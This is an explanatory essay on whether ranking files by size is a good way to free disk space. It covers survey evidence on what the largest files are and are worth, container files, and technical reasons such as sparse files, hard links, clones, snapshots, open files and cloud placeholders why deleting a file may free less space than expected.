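# Ranking files by size when freeing disk space: why the largest files may be the costliest to delete

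## What does ranking files by size do, and why is it so common?

Size-first ranking means listing the files on a disk from largest to smallest and considering them for deletion in that order. People and programs commonly start this way when a disk fills up. For example, a user might tell an AI agent, a system that runs commands and changes files itself, to "free up 50 GB". The user hasn't said which files to delete, so the agent has to choose, and deleting the largest ones will reach 50 GB soonest. But a file's size shows only how much space deleting it would free. The loss to the user depends on other things, such as whether anyone can download or rebuild the file, whether another copy exists, and who still uses it. A 50 GB file could be a forgotten download or the only recording of a wedding. Whether the largest files tend to be the valuable ones is an open question, with little direct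 evidence.

### Files, dates and an example disk

A file is a named sequence of bytes that the computer stores as one unit. A folder is a named list of files and other folders, with almost no size of its own. Each file also has dates. *Icicle* (Pan, Chard and colleagues, 2026), a system for indexing the storage of supercomputers, keeps three for every file: when it was last read, when its contents last changed, and when its metadata (such as the owner and permissions) last changed. The same record includes the file's size. A program can fetch all of this without opening the file, which is a good part of the appeal of sorting by size.

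Some files are containers for other files or records. A virtual machine disk is a single file that serves as the hard disk of a simulated computer and holds its programs and documents. A database file holds many records that a program looks up and updates in place. An archive packs many files into one. A list sorted by size shows each of these as one line, however much it contains.

A cache, by contrast, holds copies of data kept for speed. The originals exist elsewhere, or a program can rebuild the copies. Apple's *Free up storage space on Mac*, for example, describes system caches that a Mac clears when it starts in safe mode and then recreates as needed.

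The disk below is invented, but there is nothing exotic on it. Every row except F is a single file.

| | Item | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Virtual machine disk | 120 GB apparent, 70 GB allocated | unchanged for 14 months |
| B | Family video | 48 GB | from 2019 |
| C | Database | 35 GB | changed today |
| D | Archive of an old laptop | 30 GB | three years old |
| E | Downloaded AI model weights | 26 GB | used two months ago |
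| F | Build and package caches | 22 GB in 90,000 small files | – |
| G | Operating system installer | 6 GB | – |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Build and package caches hold the compiled pieces of software and downloaded components that programming tools leave behind. A file's length (its apparent size) can be greater than the disk space its contents occupy (its allocated size).

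### The fewest deletions

To rank files by size, an agent measures every file, sorts them from largest to smallest, and deletes from the top until the sizes add up to the target. On the example disk, the target is 50 GB and A comes first. A is larger than the target whether the agent uses the 120 GB or the 70 GB figure, so the agent deletes A and stops without considering B.

No other order can reach the target in fewer deletions than deleting files from largest to smallest. Any selection of *m* files can be turned into the *m* largest on the disk by replacing files one at a time with others at least as large, which never lowers the total. So if any *m* files add up to at least 50 GB, the *m* largest do too, and deleting files from largest to smallest frees 50 GB in at most *m* deletions.

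On the example disk, B and G total 54 GB, so deleting those two files is enough. B and A total 168 GB by apparent size, but deleting both still takes two deletions, and A alone would have been enough.

The proof shows only that deleting the largest files first minimises the number of deletions. This method can destroy more data than necessary, since deleting A overshoots the target by at least 20 GB, while deleting B and G overshoots it by 4 GB. The proof also assumes that deleting a file frees the size shown in the list, which is often not true. Most importantly, it counts every deletion equally, whatever the file contains.

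The proof still works if we loosen that last assumption slightly and suppose only that losing a larger file is never worse than losing a smaller one. Each swap then leaves the total loss the same or lower, so deleting the largest files first minimizes the total loss as well as the number of files deleted. If losing larger files tends to be worse, a swap can increase the total loss and the proof fails. The argument that size-first ranking is safe therefore depends on what people keep in their large files, which sorting by size cannot establish.

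Still, deleting fewer files has an advantage. Someone has to decide whether to delete each one, and reviewing three files is much less work than reviewing three thousand. An article from Red Hat, the Linux company, recommends a tool called topdiskconsumer for clearing space in a hurry with "minimum detective work". The tool lists the largest files and folders, along with older files. A short list can also help a person be careful, because it leaves time to find out what each item is. But an agent that deletes A and stops has made only one decision, so if that decision is wrong, the whole cleanup is wrong.

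### A habit with official backing

Using file size to choose what to delete dates back to at least the early 1990s. Shneiderman (1992), in *Tree Visualization with Tree-Maps*, introduced the treemap, which fills the screen with rectangles, one per file, each with an area proportional to the file's size. The algorithm slices the screen vertically for the top level of folders, horizontally for the next, and continues alternating at each lower level. The stated goal was to help users quickly spot the larger files and consider deleting them when the hard disk was full. Shneiderman also proposed using colour to show a file's type, owner, age or frequency of use.

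Support pages from large companies now give much the same advice. Microsoft's *Free up drive space in Windows* tells users to sort a folder by size so that the largest files appear first, then delete what they no longer need or move it to an external drive. This step comes after removing temporary files, and Microsoft tells readers to try the steps in order, so its advice isn't purely size-first. Apple points Mac users to built-in utilities for finding the files that take up space.

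Adobe comes closer to the pure form in its advice for Adobe Commerce, a platform for online shops, on what to do when a server runs out of disk space. The article supplies a command that prints the 20 largest files, as things that might be "good candidates for clearing", and the output ends with a plea to clear unwanted data as soon as possible. (The command also prints a list of folders, but as published it does not add up what the folders contain, so only the list of files is a ranking by size.)

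That command collects each file's owner and date along with its size, but a formatting step then removes the owner and date, so each line of the result shows only a size in megabytes and a path. The same article warns never to delete anything under one particular folder, because doing so can corrupt the storage that all the servers in the cluster share. Someone who has only the list of 20 files will not see that warning.

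System administrators tend to ask a narrower question. Pan and colleagues list typical queries for large storage systems, including one for files above 100 GB that nobody has read in six months, which filters by date as well as size.

### Why it works on real disks

Sorting files by size helps free disk space because a few files hold most of the bytes.

Walker (2006), in *A Distributed File System for a Wide-Area High Performance Computing Infrastructure*, reports the file sizes on a scratch disk (temporary working space for running jobs) on one cluster of the TeraGrid, a network of American research supercomputers. The disk held 143,190 files totaling 864 GB. Only 2,523 of the files, or 1.76%, were larger than 100 MB, but those held 90% of the bytes. The 130 largest held 302 GB, so freeing 50 GB would have taken at most 22 deletions, starting with the largest file. Deleting every file of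 a quarter of a megabyte or less, about 112,000 of them, would have freed under 5 GB.

This is an old snapshot of one scientific system, and home computers are not much like it. It is also weak support for deleting the largest files, because the computing centre automatically removed anything that had gone unread for more than ten days, and Walker therefore took the files that remained to be in active use. Ranking by size would have found plenty of space to free on that disk, but the files at the top of the list would have been data for people's current jobs.

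Other surveys have found the same lopsidedness. Feitelson's *Metrics for Mass-Count Disparity* measures it by comparing two curves, one for the share of files below a given size and one for the share of bytes in those files. The curves give a "joint ratio", a generalised version of the 80/20 rule. In a 1993 survey of about 12 million files on Unix systems, the ratio was 11/89, meaning that the largest 11% of the files held 89% of the bytes. Half of all the bytes were in 0.34% of the files. A count of 18 million files at the Hebrew University in 2005 gave almost identical figures. In that count, users' files were more lopsided than system files, with a ratio of 7/93 compared with 12/88.

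Newer counts from supercomputers show the same general pattern, but differ in how extreme it is. Lockwood (2014), in *Storage Utilization in the Long Tail of Science*, examined a scratch system of 1.2 petabytes (1.2 million GB) in San Diego. There, 99.9% of the files were 512 MB or smaller, but files above 1 GB took up half of the used space. Files under 64 MB still took up more than a fifth. George, Hanley and colleagues (2024), in *Utilization Trends and I/O Patterns in the Orion-Lustre Filesystem*, found nearly 3 billion files on the main storage of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. About 90,000 of them, or 0.003%, were larger than 256 GiB (roughly 275 GB). Multiplying that count by that minimum size shows that these files held at least 11% of the data.

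The evidence for personal computers is thinner. Dinneen and Nguyen (2021), in *How Big Are Peoples' Computer Files*, collected the sizes of 49 million files from 348 people. Half of the files were under about 5.4 KB, while the average was 1.5 MB. The study does not report shares of disk space, but these two figures imply that the smaller half of the files held less than 0.2% of the bytes. *Saving Storage Space Using Files on the Web* (2025) found a small number of large files, mostly videos, on its participants' drives, and recommends checking the largest ones first for copies on the web. In *HippoCamp* (2026), a test of AI agents on simulated personal computers, a few large video, audio or document files also dominate storage, but the file collections were assembled for the test and so are weak evidence about real disks.

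I would trust the overall pattern, then, more than any single percentage.

### What a list of single files leaves out

All these counts treat each file separately, and so does the list that an agent sorts. This hides F, whose 90,000 files together take up 22 GB, nearly as much as the model weights in E. They average about 240 KB each, so none comes near the top 20, and in a complete listing they would be 90,000 lines near the bottom. Research can miss them too, because the program that Dinneen and Nguyen used skipped hidden files and the common system folders, and caches are often stored in those places.

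Ranking folders by their total size brings such files into view. *Using Claude to free 200GB from a full disk* (2026), a blog post about cleaning up a Mac with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, describes checking the free space and then listing the 20 biggest folders, which soon led to 20 GB of caches. Ranking folders takes more steps than sorting files, because a folder's total includes everything in its subfolders. The top result is usually something as broad as the user's whole library folder, which nobody could delete, so the search has to go down a level at a time. Caches are also often scattered, so F might show up as several medium-sized folders instead of a single 22 GB one.

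## What are the largest files on a disk, and are they the most valuable?

In the early 2000s, the largest files on Windows desktops were mostly videos, databases, and a mixture of backups, virtual disks and disc images. A small study from 2025 again found mostly videos. None of this research covered what owners thought their largest files were worth, so the claim that the largest files are often the most valuable rests more on argument than on measurement.

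### What surveys found at the top of the list

The most detailed survey by file type is more than twenty years old. For *A Five-Year Study of File-System Metadata*, Agrawal, Bolosky and colleagues emailed a scanning program to Microsoft employees every autumn from 2000 to 2004. About 22% of the recipients ran it each year, and it collected the sizes and dates of the files on 63,398 file systems (each roughly one drive, as Windows presents it). For privacy, the researchers didn't read the file names, so they sorted files by extension (the letters after the last dot).

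They then plotted how many bytes were in files of each size. The plot had two humps, with a dip at around 64 MB. To explain the hump of larger files, they split the 2004 data into video, databases (including Outlook's mail files) and "blobs" (binary large objects). Most of the bytes in large files belonged to these three groups. The files that counted as large were smaller then than now, since half of all bytes were in files under about 9 MB.

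The blob group includes backups, virtual hard disks, copies of whole drives and images of installation discs. It also includes crash dumps, which record what was in memory when something failed, and the file where Windows saves the computer's memory when it hibernates. Windows can write a new hibernation file whenever it needs one, but a backup might hold the only surviving data from a computer that no longer works. The published chart counts both in one total, so it doesn't show how much of that space held files someone would have missed.

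The other two groups have the same problem. The examples below are illustrations and don't come from any count.

| What is at the top | Someone can probably replace it | It may be the only copy |
|---|---|---|
| Video | A downloaded film | A family recording |
| Mail file | Outlook's local copy of a mailbox on a server (.ost) | A personal mail archive (.pst) |
| Disk or disc image | An operating system installer (.iso) | A virtual machine's disk (.vhd) |
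| File a program wrote by itself | A crash dump (.dmp) | A backup (.bak) |

A file type can take up much of a disk without appearing at the top of a list sorted by file size. In every year of the survey, Windows program libraries (.dll files) took up more total space than any other type, though each one is usually small. Virtual hard disks took up less, but their share was growing fast.

*A Study of Practical Deduplication* (Meyer and Bolosky, 2011) examined 857 desktop computers at Microsoft and found that virtual disks were again among the file types taking up the most space in 2009. The study also compared the contents of the files to see how much space a company could save by storing identical data once. The ten leading types of exact duplicate include installation disc images, which averaged 436 MB, but not virtual disks. Yet virtual disks rank first among the types where comparing files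 piece by piece finds repeated data that comparing whole files misses. Exact copies of virtual disks therefore seem to be uncommon, even though much of their content, such as operating system files, may exist on many other machines.

Software developers' workstations are a poor guide to what other people keep. Dinneen and Julien (2019), in *What's in People's Digital File Collections?*, sorted the files of 348 volunteers by type. In collections used only for personal matters, images typically made up 22–29% of the files and video 1% at most. Databases and backups numbered about a dozen files each. These counts don't show which types used the most space, but Dinneen and Nguyen measured file sizes in the same 348 collections and found that most files were under 8 MB and that files over 32 MB were rare. The 20 largest files on a personal computer are therefore unusual, and we can learn almost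 nothing about them from the typical file on the disk.

### Nine people's largest files

Only one of these studies looked at individual people's largest files one by one, and it is tiny. For *Saving Storage Space Using Files on the Web*, published in March 2025, Kevin Saric and three colleagues recruited ten Windows users through a website for research volunteers. Each volunteer ran a short script that listed the 25 largest files in their user folder. One dropped out, seven sent full lists, and script errors left the other two with four files and one file, for a total of 180 files from nine people.

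The files ranged from 4 MB to 27 GB, with a median of 163 MB and a mean of 796 MB. Six of the nine people had videos on their lists. Several films had no recorded source, and the team suspected they had come through file-sharing networks. One person had six files with "Zoom meeting" in the name, and all 25 files on another person's list came from a video-downloading website. The lists also included eight programs or installers and three zip archives.

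No file appeared on two people's lists, but with only nine people, this does not show that the files were unique. A film that thousands of others have on their disks could easily appear on only one list.

Windows often attaches a hidden note to a downloaded file, recording the web address it came from. After 95 days, the team tried those addresses and found 1.53 GB publicly available. Windows may also record the page that linked to the file, but those pages led to only 46 MB. The study doesn't give the total size of the 180 files, but 180 times the mean of 796 MB is about 143 GB, so anyone could download roughly 1% of the data again from its recorded address. The published counts don't quite agree, and one breakdown adds up to only 155 files, but that would make the total 123 GB and the share would still be about 1%.

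Practically all of that 1%, or 1.53 GB, belonged to one volunteer, so the other eight would have freed almost no space this way. The study gives an average of 170.5 MB per person and a standard deviation of 511.4 MB, almost exactly three times the average. For nine people, the standard deviation can be at most three times the average, and it reaches that limit only if one person accounts for the whole amount.

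The abstract gives a more favorable figure, 989 MB per user. Most of it comes from files that the team presumed the owner could still get, either from a location on the same computer or by logging in to a mail or cloud account, though nobody tested the logins. Three of the local files were archives of 1 to 2 GB each, of a type common for graphic novels, that had been extracted from zip files on the owner's disk. Those three account for 3 to 6 GB of the 7.36 GB that the team presumed recoverable through the linking addresses. If the owner had since deleted the zip files, the archives could not be recovered that way. Even 989 MB is only about 6% of the 16 GB that the average volunteer's listed files took up.

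The other 99% was not necessarily irreplaceable. About half of the files had no recorded source, and people can usually find another copy of a popular film. The script also searched only user folders, and the published version skips hidden folders, including the one where many Windows programs keep their caches. It may therefore have missed some of the largest and least valuable files on these computers. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that a big file that looks like a download will be easy to download again.

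### A study that asked about value, but not about size

A direct test of the claim would ask people to score their files for value and then compare the scores with the sizes. Wijnhoven and Amrit (2010), in *Evaluating the Applicability of a Use Value-Based File Retention Method*, ran something close to this at Capgemini Netherlands, a consultancy. They invited 654 people in its financial services business, and 77 took part. Most picked five of their own files and answered five questions about each:

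- How badly would losing it affect the business?
- What would it cost to rebuild?
- What would a competitor gain from having it?
- Does the law require the company to keep it?
- How quickly does it lose its value?

Each answer scored from 0 to 4, so a file's value could range from 0 to 20. Wijnhoven and Amrit compared the scores of 387 files with each file's type and age, how recently it had changed, how often the person said they used it, and the person's grade in the company. They did not include size. Their table of nine earlier methods for deciding which files to keep does not list size among the important attributes either. Most of its entries concern file type or how often and how recently someone used the file.

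File type made no significant difference to a file's value, but the user's grade was strongly related to it. *The Applicability of a Use Value-Based File Retention Method* (Wijnhoven, Amrit and Bax, 2011) reports the same two findings and adds a prototype that applies such a retention policy automatically. How often people used a file had a statistically significant but weak relation to its value. The test result in the 2010 paper implies that frequency of use accounted for about 8% of the variation in scores.

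The finding about file type applies only to office documents, because participants could choose only Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The study included no videos, databases or virtual disks. Participants also picked the files themselves and may have passed over the worthless ones. The study is still useful for showing that the scores depended so much on who was using the file, because a list of files by size doesn't include that information.

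### Container files

The best argument that large files are valuable is that some of them contain many smaller files. Suppose someone packs 3,000 documents from an old job into one archive. The documents are worth the same as before, but they have moved from the bottom of the size list to the top. Anyone working down the list can now delete all 3,000 with one command, after seeing only one name and one date.

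A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Say that each document has a probability *p* of being something the owner will need and can't replace. If the documents are independent of one another, an archive of *n* documents contains at least one such document with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each of the 3,000 documents in an archive independently has a one in a thousand chance of being worth keeping, the chance that at least one is worth keeping is about 95%. A person who opened a few dozen at random and found only junk would probably be wrong to conclude that the whole archive is junk. If the chance for each document is one in ten thousand, the chance that at least one is worth keeping is still 26%.

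The formula assumes the documents are independent, but documents in one archive tend to be lost or saved together. If the owner made a second copy of the archive before leaving the job, all 3,000 are safe. The values of *p* are also invented. Still, the formula shows that containers are different because the chance of a serious loss grows with the number of things inside.

A container's size is not the same as the number of things inside it, though. Item A on the example disk, the virtual machine disk, might hold an operating system, some installed programs and 2 GB of client work. Nearly all of its value would be in the client work, but the operating system and programs, which anyone could reinstall, would take up nearly all of its space. Meyer and Bolosky's finding about repeated data inside virtual disks is consistent with this. Item A could be the worst file on the disk to delete, but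 its size would still be a poor measure of the loss.

### Effort and survival

Large files may also be valuable because they take time to make. Someone had to film for two hours to make a two-hour video, and the results of a long simulation may have taken a computer weeks to produce. Gros, Kaczor and Marković (2011), in *Neuropsychological constraints to human data production on a global scale*, treat the cost of making a video as depending on its resolution and the time it took to shoot.

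Of the factors that make a video file large, only the shooting time reflects effort, and even that is doubtful. A higher camera setting produces a larger file of the same wedding, and a phone left recording in a pocket produces a large file with no useful footage. The effort may also be someone else's. A feature film takes hundreds of people years to make, but a person who downloaded it can download it again in a few minutes.

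People see their largest files whenever they look for space to free, so they may have already considered deleting a large file several times and kept it. Dinneen and Nguyen suggest that people's largest files may stand out in their memory, though they didn't measure this. If both are true, forgotten junk should be mostly small, and the large files that remain should be mostly wanted.

Agrawal and colleagues found some evidence that doesn't support the argument. They compared 6,536 pairs of snapshots, each pair showing the same file system in consecutive years. They had expected people to delete large files to make room for new ones, but the deleted files had much the same spread of sizes as files in general. This suggests that owners were neither singling out their largest files for deletion nor protecting them.

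This is the closest these surveys come to measuring a link between size and value, and it shows none, but the evidence is weak. Small files dominate any count, so a real pattern among the 20 largest files could easily be hidden. Programs as well as people delete files. The researchers also matched files by their full path, so renaming a folder made everything inside it look deleted. And the disks were on average less than half full, so many of these people had little reason to clean up.

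Keeping a file doesn't prove much about how its owner values it either. *Information School academics and the value of their personal digital archives* (Cox) used interviews and tours of people's storage, and describes academics who placed little value on their files beyond immediate use, had no sentimental attachment to them and did little to look after them. People like this keep large files because deleting them is a chore. In the 2025 study of nine Windows users, half of the largest files had gone unchanged for more than 19 months, which could happen with either a treasured recording or a film nobody got round to deleting.

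### Large junk and small treasures

Many large files are worthless. An installer is usually no longer needed once the program is installed. A log file can grow for months because of one repeated error message, and a download that stopped at 90% takes up 90% of the space and may not open. Some files like these were among the largest in the surveys. The Microsoft blobs included crash dumps and hibernation files, and three of the nine Windows users had programs or installers among their largest files.

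Small files can be worth more than anything on the list. The private key to a cryptocurrency wallet fits in less than a kilobyte, and losing the only copy can mean losing the money. A 100,000-word novel is about 600 KB as plain text, so on the example disk it would rank among the small cache files in F.

These cases refute the strongest form of the claim, that the most valuable things on a disk are its largest files. They matter less to someone who deletes the largest files first, because that person would almost never get down to a 600 KB manuscript. The manuscript is at risk when it is stored inside something large. If the writer worked in a virtual machine, the novel is part of item A, and deleting A deletes the novel too.

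### More valuable, but by how much?

Even if larger files tend to be more valuable, deleting them first could still be the best policy, depending on how fast value rises with size. Gros and colleagues offer a theory about this, based on the sizes of several hundred million files on public websites.

They assume that people produce as much information as they can for a given perceived cost. If *c*(*s*) is the perceived cost of a file of size *s*, the mathematics then predicts that the share of files with that size is proportional to

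exp(−λ*c*(*s*)),

where λ is a constant. If perceived cost rose in proportion to size, very large files would be extremely scarce. If it rose with the logarithm of size, the formula would become a power law, *s*^(−λ), which leaves room for many more of them. The sizes of image files on the web looked roughly like a power law. Audio and video files fitted a related curve, which the theory produces when the square of the logarithm also counts. The team found no sign of the pattern that proportional cost would produce. They concluded that people perceive both the costs and the benefits of information on a logarithmic scale, much as they perceive the brightness of a light.

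If that is right, going from 1 MB to 1 GB adds no more perceived value than going from 1 KB to 1 MB. If a file's value is the base-10 logarithm of its size in kilobytes, a single 50 GB file scores 7.7, while fifty 1 GB files score 6 each, or 300 in total. Deleting the 50 GB file frees as much space as deleting the fifty smaller ones, but loses about a fortieth of the value. Although a larger file is always more valuable under this rule, it is still far better to delete the largest first.

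I would use the theory only for that illustration. Nobody asked the people who made these files what they were worth, and other processes can produce similar curves. The fits also left out files over 10 GB, which make up most of the example disk. More importantly, perceived value is an average over many files, so it can understate the loss of a particular file, such as the only recording of a wedding.

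The illustration shows that size-first ranking can make sense even if large files are more valuable. For it to fail, value would have to rise at least roughly in proportion to size, or vary so much among large files that size is a very poor guide to what to delete. The evidence points to the second. Surveys have measured which types of file are the largest, and every major type among them includes both replaceable and irreplaceable files.

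A file from the top 20 is probably more likely to be a serious loss than a file picked at random from the whole disk, but that comparison shows little because many files on a disk are easy to replace. In the Microsoft survey, an average of 76% of the files on a disk in 2004 had not changed since being copied there, and many of those were probably ordinary program files. It is fair to call the largest files often valuable, mainly because so many are containers or recordings, but none of these studies measured whether they are often the most valuable.

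## How much space does deleting a large file free?

Deleting a large file can free much less space than its listed size, and sometimes none. On the example disk, the virtual machine disk (item A) has a listed size of 120 GB but occupies only 70 GB, and deleting it might free less than 70 GB.

A disk stores data in small units called blocks, often 4 KB each. The file system, the part of the operating system that organises files, records which blocks hold each file's contents. Deleting a file normally removes one reference to its blocks without erasing them, and the file system can reuse a block only when nothing else refers to it. So deleting a file can free less than its allocated size if something else is still using some of its blocks.

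### Files with gaps in them

A program can set a file's length to 2 GB without writing 2 GB of data. The file system records the length but sets aside no blocks for the empty stretch, and reading that stretch returns zeros. A file with gaps like this is called a sparse file. GNU's *du invocation*, the manual for a standard disk-usage command, includes a one-line example that creates a 2 GiB file occupying almost no space.

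Virtual machines make heavy use of this. The simulated computer needs a disk with a fixed capacity, say 120 GB, but the host (the real computer) can wait to allocate blocks until the virtual machine writes to them, which is called thin provisioning. Item A takes up less disk space than its length suggests because its virtual machine has written to only part of its simulated disk so far.

The difference can be much bigger than that. Docker, which runs programs in isolated environments called containers, keeps all of them on a Mac in one disk image, a file that works like a disk. Its documentation gives an example of an image with an apparent size of 64 GB that occupies about 2.3 GB. OrbStack, an alternative to Docker's own Mac app, creates an 8 TB file even on computers with far smaller disks, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. A ranking by apparent size would put that file at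 the top even if OrbStack had barely been used.

Small files, by contrast, can take up more space than their size, because even a three-byte file can occupy a whole block. With 4 KB blocks, each of the 90,000 cache files in F wastes about 2 KB on average, which adds only about 180 MB to F's 22 GB.

### Files that share blocks

A hard link is an additional name for an existing file. Suppose a 10 GB video has one name in the Films folder and another in the Backup folder. Both names lead to the same blocks, so deleting one frees nothing, and deleting both frees 10 GB. According to *unlink(2)* in the Linux man-pages, the space becomes reusable once the last name is gone and no program has the file open.

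Measuring folders doesn't always reveal this. The du command counts a hard-linked file only once, under the first folder in the command that contains it. If the command lists Films before Backup, the 10 GB appears under Films, but deleting Films wouldn't free it.

WinSxS, the folder where Windows keeps its system components, is a well-known example. In the sample output in Microsoft's *Determine the Actual Size of the WinSxS Folder*, File Explorer lists the folder at 4.98 GB, but 4.38 GB of that is shared with the rest of Windows through hard links, and the folder's own overhead is only 507 MB. Deleting the folder by hand could also stop the computer from starting.

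Clones are harder to spot. When someone duplicates a file on a recent Mac, the file system usually makes a clone, a second file that points to the same blocks, and writes new blocks only where one of the two later changes (copy-on-write). Unlike hard links, clones are separate files, so editing one doesn't change the other.

The Eclectic Light Company's *When the Finder’s size ‘on disk’ is misleading* (2026) measured the effect with a virtual machine on a 120 GB partition:

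| | Apparent size | "On disk" in the Finder | Space it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 107.41 GB | 53.83 GB | 53.83 GB |
| Clone | 107.41 GB | 54.57 GB | 0.74 GB |

Deleting the clone at that point would have freed less than 1 GB, rather than the expected 54 GB or so. Deleting the original instead would have been no better, because the clone still used nearly all of the original's blocks.

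The test then filled the clone with new data until the partition had less than 1 GB left. The clone was using 65.05 GB of its own, but the Finder still showed 54.57 GB. The Finder's figure was first far too high and then more than 10 GB too low. Allocated size is a better guide than apparent size, but it isn't even a reliable upper limit on the space freed when the tool reporting it miscounts the space clones use.

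All of this sharing follows one rule. Let *R*(*b*) be the set of everything that refers to block *b*. Deleting a set of items *D* then frees

freed(*D*) = the total size of all blocks *b* for which *R*(*b*) ⊆ *D*.

A block becomes free only if the deletion removes everything that refers to it. If two unmodified clones of a 54 GB file share all their blocks, deleting only one frees 0 GB and deleting both frees 54 GB, so adding up the sizes in a list does not give the space freed.

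This also invalidates the earlier proof that deleting the largest files first takes the fewest deletions. Suppose three such clones were at the top of the list and the target was 50 GB. Someone working down the list would free no space until they had deleted all three, while deleting the family video (B) and the installer (G) would free 54 GB in two deletions.

### Deleted files that still take up space

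A snapshot is a record of a disk's contents at one moment. Making one takes almost no time or space, because it refers to the blocks already there. If someone later deletes a file, the snapshot still refers to that file's blocks, so the file system has to keep them.

The Eclectic Light Company's *Aren’t snapshots purgeable?* (2026) describes a test on a 100 GB partition divided into two volumes, which share their free space. The steps were:

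1. Fill the first volume with 94.8 GB of large files, leaving 5.08 GB free.
2. Take a snapshot with Time Machine, the Mac's backup system.
3. Delete the files and empty the Trash.
4. Copy a 12.89 GB file to the second volume.

The Finder blocked the copy for lack of space. Copying the file to the first volume usually made macOS delete the snapshot and free the space, but at least twice it did not. After the deletion, Disk Utility sometimes showed only 5.08 GB available and sometimes counted the snapshot's 94.8 GB as available.

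Old files are especially likely to be affected. Since A hasn't changed for 14 months, any snapshot of that disk from those months refers to all of its blocks. A cache file written after the latest snapshot isn't in any snapshot, so deleting it frees its space immediately. The delay also lets the owner recover A from a snapshot if deleting it was a mistake. Time Machine normally removes its own local snapshots after 24 hours.

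Another option is to delete the snapshots, but this also deletes the older versions of files stored in them. *Mac-Tipp*, a German guide to doing this, describes a Mac with 13 local snapshots that held almost 35 GB. Snapshot sizes are also hard to add up. Disk Utility can show a "private size" for each snapshot, which is roughly the space that deleting only that snapshot would recover, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Understanding snapshot data in Disk Utility* (2021). If two snapshots both contain a deleted 10 GB file, the file isn't included in either private size, but deleting both snapshots frees 10 GB.

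Open files cause a similar problem on Linux and macOS. Say a web server has a 20 GB log open. Deleting the log removes its name, so it disappears from every listing, but the server can keep writing to it. The 20 GB becomes free only when the server closes the file or stops.

An agent that deletes the log may see that the file is gone but free space hasn't changed, and wrongly conclude that it needs to delete more. It would then move on to the next file on the list, when restarting the server would have been enough.

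### Files stored in the cloud

Some files in a listing take up almost no disk space. OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage service, can list a file under its usual name while keeping the contents online, then download them when someone opens the file. A 40 GB video stored this way might use almost no local space.

Deleting an online-only file is one of the worst ways to free disk space, because the file has no local copy to remove. According to Microsoft's *Save disk space with OneDrive Files On-Demand for Windows*, deleting such a file removes it from OneDrive on every device and online. The owner can restore it from the online recycle bin for up to 30 days with a personal account, or 93 days with a work or school account. For files that do have a local copy, the "Free up space" command is the safe choice because it removes only that copy.

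Inspecting dataless files can also use up disk space, because reading them downloads their contents. *Getting Ready for Dataless Files* quotes Apple's guidance that developers should avoid unnecessary downloads. An agent that reads every large file to look for duplicates could download hundreds of gigabytes and fill the disk.

### When the space is inside a container file

Sometimes the data worth deleting is inside a large file that the owner needs to keep, such as a virtual machine's disk image. Deleting the data from within the virtual machine changes only the virtual machine's own map of its disk. The host still stores every block that was ever written to, so freeing the space takes an extra step.

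The host can reclaim the space only after the virtual machine signals which blocks are no longer in use. This signal is called TRIM, and on Linux the fstrim command sends it. *docker for mac disk space* (2017) demonstrates this with a 1 GiB file. The user deletes the file inside a Docker container, but the disk image on the Mac returns to about its original size only after the user runs fstrim.

According to Docker's current documentation, deleting a whole Docker image (the template for creating containers) frees space on the Mac within seconds or minutes, depending on the format of the disk image. Deleting files inside a running container still doesn't free space on the Mac automatically, but Docker has a separate command to reclaim it. OrbStack's disk image shrinks automatically.

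Ordinary Mac disk images also vary in whether they shrink automatically. According to a guide from DaisyDisk, a program that displays disk use, sparse images only grow, so the owner has to compact them with a separate command. But The Eclectic Light Company's *How disk images and VMs are more efficient* (2025) describes an image in a different format that shrank when unmounted to just over 17 GB, under 5% of its nominal size.

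Docker's settings include a slider for the maximum size of the disk image. Lowering it deletes the current disk image and every container and Docker image inside, even though it looks like a safe way to recover space.

Databases behave much like virtual disks. SQLite, a database engine that keeps a whole database in one file, normally marks the space from deleted rows as reusable without shrinking the file. If C, the 35 GB database, were an SQLite file and its owner deleted 25 GB of old records, the file would still be 35 GB. New records could fill the freed space, but other programs couldn't use it.

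The VACUUM command rebuilds the file without the gap. It copies the remaining data to a temporary file and then writes it back over the original, which can require free space of up to twice the original file's size. For C that could be 70 GB, so VACUUM may fail on a disk that is already full. VACUUM INTO instead writes a compact copy to a new file, which can be on another drive, and leaves the original unchanged. The original still takes up 35 GB until someone replaces it.

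VACUUM also removes the remains of deleted records, which a specialist might otherwise recover, so it makes sense to check that the deletion was right before rebuilding the file.

### A cache that grew past 1 TB

In June 2026, a developer with a nearly full 2 TB Mac posted a bug report on the forum of Cursor, an AI code editor whose agents can build and test software. The report was titled *Devcontainer `/tmp/cursor-sandbox-cache` grew to ~1.15 TB inside OrbStack/Docker writable layers*. Cursor had been creating new build caches for session after session and never removing them. Because the work ran in containers, the caches accumulated inside OrbStack's disk image.

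On the Mac, a list of the largest files would have shown that disk image as a single entry. Deleting it would have freed more than 1 TB, but it would also have deleted every container, every Docker image and any databases stored there. The project folders would have survived because they were on the Mac itself.

The developer looked inside instead. One container had grown to 1.08 TB and another to 160 GB. The developer measured the folders in the larger one and found a 999 GB cache folder containing 264 folders, 218 of which held compiled Rust code. Ranking individual files would have been little use even here, since the largest in the published listing were only 696 MB. Two of those had the same name, size and date but were in different folders, so they might have been two copies or one file with two hard links.

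The developer first confirmed that the projects were stored outside the containers, closed the sessions, and deleted only cache folders more than seven days old. That cut the larger container to 37.6 GB. After checking that this container still worked, the developer cleared the remaining caches in both. A Cursor employee confirmed the bug and said the cleanup was safe because the tools would rebuild the caches when needed.

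Docker's standard command for removing unused data deletes all stopped containers. Running it while these two were stopped would have cleared the caches, but also deleted everything else that existed only inside those containers.

In this case, the space gained did not match the amount deleted. The first deletion removed about 1.04 TB from the container, but free space on the Mac rose by only about 670 GB. The second removed about 180 GB, and free space rose by roughly 430 GB. Nobody on the forum explained the mismatch. A delay in releasing blocks from the first deletion would fit these figures, but other programs may also have been using or freeing space in the meantime.

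### How to check the gain

Most of these problems are quick to check for before deleting anything:

| Possible problem | Check | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse file | `ls -ls` on Linux or macOS | An allocated size well below the length |
| Hard links | The link count in `ls -l` | A count above 1, meaning the file has other names |
| Snapshots | `tmutil listlocalsnapshots /` on a Mac | Snapshots taken since the file appeared |
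| Open file | `lsof` followed by the file's path | Any program that has the file open |
| OneDrive placeholder | The status icon in File Explorer | A blue cloud, meaning there is no local copy |

`lsof +L1` lists deleted files that are still open, such as logs. On Windows, the DISM tool gives the true size of the WinSxS folder.

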